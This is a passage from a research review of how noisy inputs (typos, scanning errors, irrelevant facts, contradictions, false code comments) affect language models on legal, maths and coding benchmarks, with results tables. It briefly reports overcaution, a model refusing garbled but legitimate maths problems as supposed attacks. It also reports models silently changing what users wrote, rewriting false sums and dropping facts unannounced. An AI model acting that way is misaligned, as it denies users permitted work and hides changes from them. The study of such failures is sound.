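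This is encouraging, but the paper does not specify how many of the legal pages were scans, and clean digital files would be much easier to read. The F1 score can also miss decisive errors because, for short answers, it usually counts shared words. If the correct answer is "30 days", the answer "80 days" gets 50 out of 100.

### People without lawyers

In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) argue that legal benchmarks overestimate how well models would help people who represent themselves. In a typical benchmark question, an expert has already put the facts in order, removed irrelevant ones and made clear what stage the case has reached. People without lawyers have to do this themselves. About three quarters of civil cases in US state courts involve at least one party without a lawyer.

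Lou and Shin cite an experiment in which lay people and lawyers drafted claims from the same facts. Retired judges, who did not know who wrote each claim, rated the lay claims lower overall. A survey of US federal courts also found that self-represented people often leave out important facts or bury them in a long story. Lou and Shin conclude that benchmark scores show the best a model can do, while the value of AI to self-represented people depends on how it handles much worse input.

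Lou and Shin's argument is plausible, but they infer the size of the effect mainly from studies outside law, on typos, long inputs and missing information. They add a small test with 100 English multiple-choice questions from LEXam and three small OpenAI models. When they put a typo in every second, third or fourth word, accuracy generally fell, though more typos did not always lower it further, and the models' ranking changed. Surrounding the questions with irrelevant descriptions of scenery had a similar effect. With so few questions, a difference of several points could be chance, and Lou and Shin present the test only as a starting point for discussion.

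The paper's sample question shows how an ordinary typo can affect a decisive word. The program turned "not" into "nt", which is still readable. But it also swapped the letters of "on" in a phrase about an expert who valued a property "on demand of Katrina". The phrase became "no demand fo Katrina", which seems to deny that she requested the valuation.

Lou and Shin also warn that better legal reasoning could widen the gap between people with and without lawyers. Nobody seems to have measured this. Zhao and colleagues' typo experiment suggests the opposite for spelling, since larger models usually lost a smaller share of their score. Missing facts may be a bigger problem, but they are not input noise as defined here because they change what a model can correctly answer. The best reply may be to ask for them.

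Kamble and colleagues provide some evidence on lay wording, though from finance. In one of their examples, "What is the primary reason for the revenue increase in 2017?" became "Why did the company make more money in 2017?" Such rewording lowered the scores of 23 of the 24 models by 1 to 9 points, while misspelling the question never lowered a score by more than 5 points. Part of the drop may come from ambiguity, because "make more money" can refer to profit as well as revenue. Lay descriptions of legal problems are likely to be ambiguous in similar ways.

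### The missing test

Few studies appear to have tested the effects of noise directly on contracts and court records, and Lou and Shin note that robustness checks are not yet standard in legal benchmarks. LegalBench, a set of 162 legal reasoning tasks, and LexGLUE, a set of legal language tasks, could supply clean text to which noise could be added.

A good test would start with real scans of contracts and court filings, each paired with a corrected transcript. Piryani and colleagues used this design for historical documents and wrote the questions from the corrected text, so the correct answers did not depend on scanning errors. For legal documents, a lawyer should also mark the decisive items, such as dates, amounts, cross-references, names and negations.

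The tester could then compare four versions of each document:

| Version | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Noise that spares the decisive item | the original answer |
| Noise that makes the item unreadable | the original answer if it appears elsewhere, otherwise a warning |
| Noise that replaces the item with a plausible wrong one | a warning if the rest of the document contradicts it |
| Clean text with the item deliberately changed | the new answer |

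The last version shows whether the model can apply a changed term when the text is free of noise. Without this version, a tester might blame noise for a failure of legal reasoning. If the wrong item fits the rest of the document, no model can detect it from the text alone, so the tester should count those cases separately.

Scoring should require the exact number, reference or name, and should distinguish warnings from confident wrong answers. A tenant warned that the notice period is unreadable can check the paper copy, but probably won't after a confident answer of "80 days". To cover people without lawyers, the test could also include the same dispute described by a lawyer and by the person involved, provided that both descriptions contain the facts needed for the answer.

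The test would need many questions about decisive items, because even rare errors matter. If a model answers 300 such questions without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%, since a model with that error rate would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of answering them all correctly.

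## Effects on mathematics

Noise can misspell the words of a mathematics problem, change its numbers and symbols, or add facts to it. For example, a problem might read, "A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50% of them. How many rolls are left?" The trays hold 72 rolls and half remain, so the answer is 36.

| Noise in | Change | Answer to the changed text |
|---|---|---|
| words | "A bakr flls 6 tryas with 12 rols each" | 36 |
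| words | "each" is missing | 6 if there are 12 rolls in all, otherwise 36 |
| numbers | "12" becomes "17" | 51 |
| numbers | "12" becomes "1_" | anything from 30 to 57 |
| symbols | "50%" becomes "50" | 22 |
| added facts | "The oven is at 220 degrees." | 36 |
| added facts | "Yesterday each tray held 10 rolls." | 36 |
| added facts | "Two of the rolls are burnt." | 36, or 35 if the baker throws those two away first |

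A reader can repair the misspelt words, but losing "each" makes the problem ambiguous because that word indicates multiplication. If the text has been changed to say 17 rolls per tray, a model that answers 51 has answered the text it received correctly, as with the altered notice period in the lease. A tester who marks that answer against the original 36 is measuring the damage to the text rather than a weakness of the model. An added fact that is meant to be irrelevant should not change the answer, but it easily can, as the example of the burnt rolls shows.

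### Extra punctuation

In *ArithmAttack*, Ul Abedin, Qamar and colleagues (2025) left every word and number in place and inserted full stops, commas, exclamation marks, question marks, semicolons and colons at random positions. The number of marks they inserted was 10, 30 or 50% of the number of words. At 30%, the baker's problem would get about six marks: "A baker ; fills 6 trays ! with 12 rolls each , and sells 50% ? of them . How many : rolls are left?" They tested eight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, all instructed to reason step by step. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems solved.

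| Model | Clean | 10% | 30% | 50% | Retained at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.3 | 81.0 | 78.8 | 77.0 | 94% |
| Mathstral-7B | 77.6 | 75.5 | 71.3 | 70.7 | 91% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.4 | 73.3 | 73.1 | 72.2 | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 73.8 | 73.8 | 70.4 | 67.2 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61.1 | 56.0 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 81% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 49.7 | 45.1 | 36.5 | 35.6 | 72% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.1 | 41.6 | 37.8 | 36.4 | 86% |
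| Zephyr-7B | 23.3 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 10.1 | 43% |

The better models lost little accuracy, considering that the heaviest setting adds a stray mark for every two words. But many of their answers changed. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell by only 2.6 points on average over the three levels, although 16% of its previously correct answers became wrong. Those new errors alone would have lowered its accuracy by about 12 points, so wrong answers that became right must have offset more than 9 points. Some of these changes might have happened without any noise, which the experiment can't rule out because it didn't run the clean text a second time.

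Ul Abedin and colleagues conclude that noise does more harm on harder problems, because a larger share of correct answers became wrong on GSM8K than on MultiArith, a set of 180 easier problems. However, at the 50% noise level, accuracy fell by more points on MultiArith than on GSM8K for seven of the eight models. Llama-3.1-8B lost 15.6 points on MultiArith and 5.2 on GSM8K.

### Wrong numbers and lost symbols

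Small errors do even more damage in formulas than in numbers within a sentence. *OCR-EDR* (2026) lists a dropped minus sign, a misplaced exponent and a wrong fraction boundary as scanning errors that change what an expression means. *Verifiable Geometry Problem Solving* (2026) reports that recognition software read "x+1" as "x1" and "3x-4" as "3x'-4" in diagrams. Because "x1" looks like an ordinary variable name, nothing reveals the missing plus sign, and the program solves a different problem.

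An equation that includes its result has some redundancy. In "6 × 1_ = 72", for example, the missing digit has to be 2. The baker's problem lacks this redundancy because the reader has to find the result.

This kind of repair can go wrong if the original contains a mistake. *DiploMat* (2026) asked ten models to read handwritten arithmetic, including false sums, and to report first one digit and then the whole equation. In up to 13.7% of its replies, a model reported the written digit correctly but then replaced it in the equation with the digit that makes the sum true. The opposite happened in at most 1.4%. A teacher who used such a model to transcribe homework would miss some of the mistakes.

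Changing a number in a problem lowers scores much less when the tester also updates the answer key. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They reported that all 25 models tested scored lower on the new versions, and took this as a sign that the models match patterns instead of reasoning.

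In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the test on 20 of the models with a statistical method that allows for differences in difficulty between templates. Only eight models showed a significant change. The new versions also had larger numbers than the originals. Długosz and colleagues measured this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers in a problem, so each extra digit adds about 1. Allowing for the size of the numbers removed the effect in half of the remaining cases. Noise that inserts digits would also make numbers larger, and turning 12 into 142 makes the arithmetic harder as well as different.

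A newer model lost even less accuracy. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 original problems and their altered versions, and accuracy fell by 1.3 points when the model reasoned in words. Letting it write and run Python code did not make it more robust. Most of the harm from a corrupted number therefore probably comes from the mismatch between the new problem and the old answer.

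### Missing and contradictory information

When a problem is missing a number, the best reply is usually to say so. *Benchmarking Reasoning Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) deleted information from problems and found that models supplied the missing information themselves in over half of cases.

Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, deleted the final question from GSM8K problems, and models still gave the expected answer to 20 to 40% of them. The researchers suggest that the models had memorised the problems. That may be part of the reason, but some of the missing questions are easy to guess. In their example, a man buys a house, repairs it and raises its value, and the obvious question is how much profit he made.

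A misread number can also make a problem contradict itself, for example by stating that the baker sold 90 of the 72 rolls. Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues tested two small reasoning models on competition problems with an added contradiction (*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, 2026). Skywork-OR1-Math-7B did not point out the contradiction in any of 274 attempts, and in 44% of them it gave the answer to the original problem. Qwen3.5-4B reached its 16,000-token limit in 79% of attempts. If a bad scan had caused the contradiction, the original answer would be the one the user wanted, but the user would not learn that the copy was faulty.

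When problems were ranked by how predictable their wording was to Qwen3.5-4B, the model detected 23% of the contradictions in the most predictable fifth and 39% in the least predictable fifth. Models may therefore check familiar problems less carefully, although problem length explains part of the difference.

### Irrelevant facts that contain numbers

*Cutting Through the Noise* (2024) introduced ProbleMathic, a set of word problems with irrelevant numbers. Three rules keep the added facts from changing the answer. A new quantity must not be related to the existing ones, share a unit with any of them, or add numerical information about them. The oven temperature in the baker's problem follows these rules, but yesterday's rolls break the second. In one test problem, a drawer holds 11 rulers and is 80% full. Tim adds 14 larger rulers, the drawer becomes 95% full, and the question is how many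 rulers there are.

| Model | Clean | Irrelevant numbers | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 93.7 | 78.6 | 16% |
| Llama-3-70B | 86.6 | 70.7 | 18% |
| Mistral Large | 90.1 | 70.9 | 21% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 90.0 | 69.4 | 23% |
| Reka Flash | 88.3 | 61.9 | 30% |
| Llama-2-70B | 37.1 | 25.6 | 31% |
| Yi-34B | 58.8 | 36.4 | 38% |
| Command-R+ | 78.2 | 47.7 | 39% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 73.4 | 42.9 | 42% |

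The paper gives an average relative drop of about 26%, which matches the table if Command-R+ is excluded. Including that model gives about 28%. The size of the drop is also uncertain because the noisy problems may have been harder in other ways. Most of the scores on one-step problems are consistent with a test of 80 clean problems and 61 noisy ones, so the two sets can't be exact pairs.

Training on problems with irrelevant numbers helped three smaller models, Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B. The paper reports a gain of about 8% over training on clean problems, but its results table shows an average gain of about 7 points, and Llama-2-13B got slightly worse on the noisy one-step problems. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues also found that training with strong distractors helped, including on problems unlike those in the training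 set. In their tests, irrelevant text made models choose wrong steps and make arithmetic mistakes.

The same method produced a version of GSM8K with irrelevant numbers, on which the 2024 paper reports drops of 2 to 6%. With one solved example in the prompt, Yi-34B's score fell much further, from 54.3% to 38.3%. The workshop version of the paper, by Anantheswaran, Gupta and colleagues (2025), reports a maximum drop of 24%.

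Added facts seem to be harmful because of the numbers in them. Sun and colleagues inserted either general statements without numbers or sentences with numbers from other GSM8K problems. A single statement without numbers hardly affected most models. The table shows accuracy with sentences that contain numbers.

| Problems and model | Clean | One sentence added | As many as in the problem | Twice as many |
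|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, OpenAI o3 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 94.4 | 93.9 |
| GSM8K, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.2 | 95.2 | 94.5 | 94.1 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 94.1 | 84.5 | 77.3 | 67.3 |
| GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B | 63.5 | 47.5 | 26.2 | 12.0 |
| AIME 2025, OpenAI o3 | 88.7 | 87.3 | 83.3 | 80.7 |
| AIME 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.7 | 86.0 | 84.0 | 81.3 |

The results in the last two rows are less certain because the 2025 AIME, a US competition for strong school students, has only 30 problems. The comparison between the two kinds of sentence is also uneven, since sentences from other problems sound like part of a word problem and statements about physics or history do not. Some sentences from other problems may even change the answer. If "He gives 4 of them to a friend" were added to the baker's problem, a careful reader would subtract 4.

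This objection matters most for the best-known result of this kind. Mirzadeh and colleagues also added clauses to problems that were meant to be irrelevant, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. They did not release these problems, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) made 945 similar ones and found almost the same drop. GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the 945 added facts as truly irrelevant. On the problems containing those 117 facts, the accuracy of GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 0 to 2 points, which is within chance.

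The filter may have been too strict, since it rejected a clause giving last month's sale price, which most people would ignore when working out today's bill. But when a second model did the filtering and kept 36% of the facts instead of 12%, the drops in accuracy were still within chance. Numbers that are clearly irrelevant therefore do little harm to these models on school problems. Part of the original drop must have come from facts that a reasonable solver might use, though it is hard to know how much.

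### Harder problems and longer reasoning

School problems are now too easy to tell the best models apart. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) changed the text of problems from AIME 2024 and 2025 in 13 reversible ways, such as reversing the order of the words, alternating the letters of two problems, or writing the text in a grid whose rows alternate between left to right and right to left. The prompt explained how to recover the original for every change except the simplest, which inserts "not not" before numbers and adjectives.

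Even with an exact rule in the prompt, accuracy fell by an average of 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B, both open models, compared with 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of the open models' failures may be due to the limit of 32,000 tokens per reply, since decoding a text letter by letter uses up tokens needed for the solution. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52%, but mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the strange text as an attack.

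Accuracy also depended heavily on the form of the pattern. On AIME 2024, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of the problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of the grid, and 65% when it ran up and down the columns. Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell from 16% to about 1%. Both grids keep every letter and follow an equally simple rule, but vertical text separates letters that would otherwise form familiar tokens.

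Fewer studies have tested ordinary typos on hard problems. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) report that typos lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on one olympiad problem from 60% to 30%, and that rewording lowered GPT-5.2's on another from 100% to 60%. They chose these cases to show that strong models can fail, so the cases don't indicate how often such failures occur. In a sample of only seven problems from the same project, Ishraq and colleagues found that an added contradiction caused a large drop in 43% of cases, while typos and other surface changes did so in 10% or less.

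In the letter-scrambling experiment, longer reasoning helped both Qwen3 models when 30% of the words were scrambled but not when all of them were. Reasoning can also continue without reaching a result when a problem has no answer, as in the 79% of attempts that Qwen3.5-4B did not finish.

A long chain of reasoning may also distract the model. Golikov and colleagues put several unaltered problems in one prompt and scored only the last. Every open model they tested did worse on that problem than when it was given alone, and 10 to 16.5% of the attention in the middle and late layers went to the earlier problems and their solutions. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), which tested tool-using agents rather than mathematics, found little relationship between reasoning ability and robustness to noise. Reasoning models sometimes invented explanations that made the noise seem meaningful.

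### Cleaning the problem before solving it

One way to use reasoning better is to have models repair a problem before solving it. In *GSM-Noise*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) altered school maths problems to resemble the disorganised messages that real users write. The noise hurt open models such as Llama and Qwen more than closed models. Zhang and colleagues then had models remove irrelevant details and restructure the important points before solving each problem. The baker's problem with an oven temperature and several typos might become "6 trays, 12 rolls per tray, 50% sold, find the number left".

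Three ways of getting models to do this improved performance: instructions in the prompt by 2 to 12%, training on examples by 4 to 13%, and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, by 3 to 25%. These ranges are wide, so a tester can't assume a large gain for any particular model.

Zhang and colleagues describe refinement as lowering the entropy of the problem before solving it. Refinement adds no information, so it can't restore a lost digit. It can also do harm, because a model that discards the burnt rolls as irrelevant has decided, without telling the user, that they don't affect the answer. A safer version would keep the original text beside the refined one and list every number the model dropped or changed.

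### Why mathematics seems more fragile than prose

Numbers and symbols have little redundancy, which is a good explanation for why noise in them hurts performance. It can't explain all of the harm noise does in mathematics, since four typos per word severely lowered scores on GSM8K even though Zhuo and colleagues left the numerals intact.

The number of steps is another possible cause. If each of five steps has a 98% chance of being correct despite the noise, and one mistake makes the answer wrong, the chance of a correct solution is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. But the experiments don't consistently show more harm on longer problems. Most of the ArithmAttack models lost more points on the easier set, and irrelevant numbers in ProbleMathic lowered scores by 27% on one-step problems and 16% on problems with several steps. Models may be more likely to use an extra number when a problem needs only one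 operation.

Strict scoring makes mathematics look worse. A summary with one wrong detail may still get a good mark, but an answer of 35 instead of 36 gets none. The earlier typo comparison showed that entailment can look more fragile than mathematics after correcting for lucky guesses. Some losses also come from marking programs that miss correct answers. Ul Abedin and colleagues checked replies by hand and found that their program had missed 9% of Mistral-7B's correct answers on GSM8K and 12.8% of Zephyr-7B's on MultiArith.

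A tester could separate these causes by asking several questions about the same noisy text. "What does the baker make?" requires only the gist, "How many rolls are on each tray?" requires one number, and "How many rolls are left?" requires all the numbers and two steps. If accuracy falls mainly on the second question, the notation is the cause, and a further fall on the third suggests that the steps also contribute. Asking each question with four answer choices and then without them would show how much the results depend on the scoring.

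## Effects on code

A program, like a mathematical formula, has parts in which one wrong character can change the result. It also has parts that can change freely. This function, in the programming language Python, adds up all the prices below a limit:

```python
def total(prices, limit):
    result = 0  # sum of the cheap items
    for price in prices:
        if price < limit: result += price
    return result
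```

For prices of 3, 10 and 4 and a limit of 5, the function returns 7. Operators such as `<`, keywords such as `return` and, in Python, indentation must be exact. The programmer can freely choose the names, the comments (notes after a `#`, which the computer skips) and most of the other spacing.

| Change | Part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `<` becomes `>` | exact | returns 10 |
| `return` becomes `retrun` | exact | the program doesn't start |
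| four more spaces before `return` | exact | returns 3, because the function stops after the first price |
| `price` becomes `p7` in all three places | free | returns 7 |
| `price` becomes `prcie` in one place only | free, but inconsistent | stops with an error |
| the comment becomes "product of all items" | free | returns 7 |

Renaming a variable or function leaves a program's behavior unchanged only if every occurrence is renamed the same way. A reversed operator, such as "<" changed to ">", is harder to notice than a misspelt keyword because the program gives a wrong answer instead of an error message.

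Noise can also occur in the request for a program. Misspelling "below" as "bleow" in "Write a function that adds up all prices below a limit" doesn't change the task. Researchers test the effect of request noise by running the program that the model writes. They test the effect of program noise by giving the model a damaged or cluttered program and asking it to complete the program, translate it or predict its output. A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

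### Noise in the request

Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs*, added three kinds of noise to requests for Python programs. The first imitated typing mistakes. The second replaced words with synonyms, such as "sequent" for "consecutive". For the third, a large Qwen model paraphrased the whole request. The table gives the percentage of problems that models solved on the first attempt on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with automatic tests.

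| Model | Clean | Typos | Synonyms | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 81.7 | 62.8 | 64.0 | 66.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 91.5 | 79.9 | 81.7 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 94.5 | 82.3 | 87.2 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95.7 | 85.4 | 87.8 | 73.8 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 85.4 | 84.1 | 90.2 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 87.8 | 92.7 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5-Codex | 97.6 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 97.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.2 | 95.1 | 97.6 | 94.5 |

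The typos were much heavier than ordinary typing errors, changing about 13% of the characters and 35% of the words. On MBPP, a set of problems that are mostly one sentence long, they changed only about 4% of the characters, and five of the six open models tested lost at most 4 points. The sixth, Qwen3-235B, lost 15.2. One HumanEval problem is worth 0.6 points, so Claude Opus 4.5's losses come to five, one and six problems and could easily be due to chance. GPT-5 lost 16 problems to typos, which is less likely to be due to chance.

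Some of the loss may also come from altered function names. A HumanEval request includes the function's name, and the automatic tests call the function by that name. If a typo changes the name and the model copies the misspelling, an otherwise correct program can fail. Yang and colleagues told the paraphrasing model to leave names and examples alone, but they don't mention protecting them from typos or synonyms.

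The paraphrase results for the Qwen models are suspicious. Paraphrasing lowered the scores of the four Qwen models tested by 22 to 25 points on HumanEval, but by only 0.4 to 7.8 points on the other two sets of problems, and it hardly affected the closed models. Three of the four Qwen models also scored exactly 69.5%, although their clean scores differed. A shared fault in the format of the requests or replies would explain these results better than a failure to understand the new wording.

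Yang and colleagues also developed a training method that needs only noisy requests, with no clean versions or correct programs. It works as follows:

1. The model corrects the noisy request. If the correction changes the length by more than half, the method discards it and keeps the noisy text.
2. The model writes 64 programs for the corrected request. The method replaces their variable names with standard ones, groups programs that have the same structure, and takes one from the largest group as its target.
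3. The model writes 32 programs for the original noisy request. Half of each program's reward depends on its similarity to the target, a quarter on whether the reply contains a code block, and a quarter on whether it avoids repeating the request.
4. Training makes programs with high rewards more likely, and the process repeats for 100 steps.

The training target is often wrong. With typos, the smallest model's target passed the tests on only 54.3% of HumanEval problems, compared with 44.9% for a randomly chosen program. The training still raised three models' scores on noisy requests by an average of 3.0 to 4.0 points. Much of this gain seems to be general improvement, because the same method raised the smallest model's scores on clean requests by about 3.2 points. The training did little for requests with missing, ambiguous or contradictory requirements. A GPT-5 grader passed the smallest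 model's replies to 6 of 57 such requests before training and 8 afterwards.

### The same formula in another form

Requests for scientific software often contain formulas, which can change form without changing meaning. For example, adding *b* to both sides turns *x* = *aᵇ* into *x* + *b* = *aᵇ* + *b*. The rules of ordinary algebra can reverse this noise.

Sarker, Downing and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing, Exploiting, and Mitigating Syntactic Robustness Failures in LLM-Based Code Generation*, made one to five such changes to the formulas in 33 requests for C programs. They compared each program's output with that of a reference program on 100 random inputs. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-70B and CodeLlama, and used extra prompting methods with the two GPT models in some runs.

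Rewriting the requests reduced correctness more when the model had to derive something from the given formula than when it only had to copy the formula into code. For example, one copying request gave Newton's law for the force between two bodies and asked for a program to calculate that force. A derivation request gave the same law but asked for the work needed to move one body, which requires integrating the formula first. On average, the programs were correct for 83.8% of copying requests and 42.9% of derivation requests. Part of this gap existed before the rewriting, which lowered correctness by about 8% for copying requests and 30% for derivation requests.

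The choice of changes mattered as well as their number, and adversarial noise again did more damage than random noise. On requests that needed mathematical reasoning, GPT-3.5 was correct 30.2% of the time when the program chose changes at random, and 14.6% when it chose the same number of changes from the half that had done the most harm in an earlier trial.

Simplifying the formulas before sending them to the model raised the average from 54.1% to 74.4%. However, the simplifier removes redundant arithmetic, which is largely what the test had added, so it would probably help less with natural differences in how people write formulas. Stronger models may also need simplification less, since the reasoning model o4-mini lost only about 2% under the most damaging set of five changes.

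### Worst-case pass rate

A test with one noisy version of each request can miss failures that another version would cause. The worst-case pass rate therefore counts a problem as solved only if the model solves every noisy version of it. With *s* versions of each problem,

worst-case pass rate = problems solved in all *s* versions ÷ all problems.

The robust drop is the fall from the clean score to the worst-case pass rate, divided by the clean score.

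Suppose a model solves 90% of the noisy versions. If it always fails on the same tenth of the problems, its worst-case pass rate (the share of problems it solves in every version) is also 90%. If its failures are independent, the rate with five versions is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Reports of this rate must therefore include the number of versions. Because answers can also vary between runs, a fair baseline would be the share of problems that the model solves in all five runs on the clean text.

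Rabbi, Ding and Yang (2025), in *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation*, used five versions of each problem in Java, C++ and JavaScript. They applied 29 types of change, most of them to all three languages, and tested six small models. The changes affected four parts of the input:

- the description of the task, with typos, synonyms, altered tenses or translation into another language and back
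- the function's name, so that `getPositive` might become `getOositive` or `catchPositive`
- the first half of a correct solution, for example with renamed variables or a loop that never runs
- the layout, such as blank lines and tabs

The table gives results for Magicoder-7B. Each cell lists the percentages of problems solved on clean text, in at least three of the five noisy versions, and in all five.

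| Changed part | Java | C++ | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 63 / 56 / 42 | 55 / 49 / 37 | 51 / 48 / 30 |
| Partial solution | 86 / 62 / 57 | 61 / 53 / 45 | 74 / 60 / 53 |
| Layout | 86 / 83 / 79 | 61 / 62 / 51 | 74 / 73 / 67 |

Clean scores are higher in the last two rows because the model received half the solution. Layout changes did the least harm. With noisy descriptions, most of the loss disappeared when the model had to solve only three of a problem's five versions instead of all five, so it usually solved such a problem in some versions and not in others. Failures with altered solutions were more consistent. In Java, the score was 62% when three successes were required and 57% when five were. This consistency is partly due to the method, because a rule such as renaming the most common variable to `VAR_0` produces the same text five times.

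The drops are also somewhat exaggerated. Rabbi and colleagues compared five noisy attempts with one clean attempt, and they describe their settings both as free of sampling and as slightly random. If the settings were random, some of the drop would have occurred without noise.

The paper's tables don't support a fixed order of robustness among programming languages, although its discussion ranks Java as the most robust and C++ as the least. When the description changed, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B lost 52% of its score in Java and 34% in C++. The older models lost the most in C++ when the partial solution changed, but their clean scores there were only 9 to 20%, so failing a few more problems could produce a large relative drop.

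In one example, whether a model wrote correct code depended on the function's name, which should not matter. CodeGen-6B wrote a correct function when the request called it `greatestCommonDivisor` but a wrong one when the name was misspelled as `grewtestCommonDivisor`, although the description still asked for the greatest common divisor of two integers.

### Characters, words and statements

Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code*, classified changes by size and location. They altered characters, words, and sentences or statements in task descriptions, comments and code, and tested five families of older models, including CodeLlama and Llama 3, on HumanEval and MBPP. Word-level changes were the most disruptive and sentence-level changes the least, while character-level changes had mixed effects. Llama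 3, a general model, was in some cases more robust than the code-specific CodeLlama.

This ranking agrees only partly with the results of Yang and colleagues. Paraphrases also hurt GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5-Codex least, but typos hurt all six open models more than synonyms did on HumanEval. Ranking changes by size can't resolve this disagreement, because changes of the same size can have very different effects. Renaming a variable and replacing `return` each alter one word, but only replacing `return` can stop a program from running. Results for program noise are easier to interpret if testers report exact and free parts separately.

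HumanEval and MBPP also consist of short exercises. A typo test on BigCodeBench comes closer to ordinary programming work because its tasks combine many different function calls.

### Gibberish names and misspelt names

Old business software written in COBOL offers a practical test of changes to the parts of code that can vary without affecting what a program does. Many banks and insurers still depend on COBOL programs, which companies now want to translate into newer languages such as Java. COBOL allows more freedom than Python in some respects, since capitalization in names doesn't matter and indentation can vary within set limits.

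Ackerman, Ibraheem and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating perturbation robustness of generative systems that use COBOL code inputs*, tested a translation system on 22 sections of COBOL code from nine programs. They made nine altered versions of each section without changing what the code did. Seven had changes such as different spacing, line breaks, comments or capital letters, and two had new names throughout the program. Some of the renamed versions kept most of each old name, as if `CUSTOMER-NAME` became `CUSTMER-NAME`, and others used gibberish.

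The Java translations were then compared on twelve yes-or-no checks, such as whether they compiled and whether another model rated them mostly accurate. About 29% of the altered versions changed the result of at least one check. Renaming had the largest effect, especially when the new names were gibberish rather than slight misspellings. Changes to spacing within lines, line breaks and capital letters came next.

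The difference between the two kinds of names makes sense, because a misspelt name still indicates what the variable holds. But the evidence is thin, since only about 44 translations involved new names, spread across seven renaming methods. The 29% also measures how often the outcome changed, whether for better or worse. One change to the line breaks often affected whether the translation was valid Java, mostly for the better.

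Ackerman and colleagues suggest standardising spacing and capital letters before translation. This takes little effort and is safe wherever spacing and capitals don't affect what the program does, but no such procedure can restore a meaningful name that has been replaced with gibberish.

### Dead code and false comments

*CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) imitated the clutter that real programs collect over the years, using meaningless names, needlessly complicated conditions and dead code, which never runs. It also added false statements as comments or as instructions to print a message. The team ran every altered program and confirmed that the function still returned the same value.

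The models had to predict the output of a short Python function for a given input. CRUXEval, a set of artificial programs, supplied 800 questions, and LiveCodeBench, which uses people's solutions to problems on the coding website LeetCode, supplied 479. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for 17 models that had to answer without reasoning. The examples show the function above with similar changes.

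| Change | Example | CRUXEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral names | `price` becomes `Var_1` | 2.4 | 8.2 |
| Complicated conditions | `not (price >= limit)` | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Dead code | `if False: result = 99` | 8.0 | 3.9 |
| All three together | | 13.2 | 15.5 |
| False comments | `# this loop never runs` | 12.0 | 16.0 |
| False printed messages | `print("this loop never runs")` | 12.3 | 15.0 |
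| Plausible wrong hint | `# returns 10` | 7.1 | 17.8 |

Replacing names with neutral ones did little harm on CRUXEval, where every function was already named `f`. On LiveCodeBench, the function names described the task, and removing them lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 16.8 points. The names may have helped the model follow the program or recognise a familiar problem. Comparing results on old and new LeetCode problems can help distinguish these explanations.

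False comments lowered scores more than dead code did on both sets. Telling the models to ignore comments hardly helped when they had to answer immediately. GPT-4o scored 64.5% on clean LiveCodeBench programs, 45.7% with false comments, and 45.9% when also told to ignore them. When DeepSeek-V3 reasoned step by step, the same instruction raised its score from 70.2% to 82.1%, still 10 points below its clean score.

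The final version of *CodeCrash* reports an average relative fall in performance of 23.2% without reasoning and 13.8% with it. Both averages give the three structural changes combined the same weight as the false comments, messages and hints, so they do not show the effect of any one kind of clutter.

Structural clutter barely affected models trained to reason at length. OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B lost at most 1.8 points when all three structural changes were present. Wrong hints, however, lowered o3-mini's score on LiveCodeBench by 19.6 points at its low reasoning setting and by 28.4 at its high setting. DeepSeek-R1 lost only 0.6 points, but used nearly three times as many tokens. QwQ-32B also resisted the hints in most cases, but on four questions it wrote more than 32,000 tokens. In one of them it worked out the right answer, then kept trying to reconcile it with the hint,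 and ended by repeating "Hmm" thousands of times.

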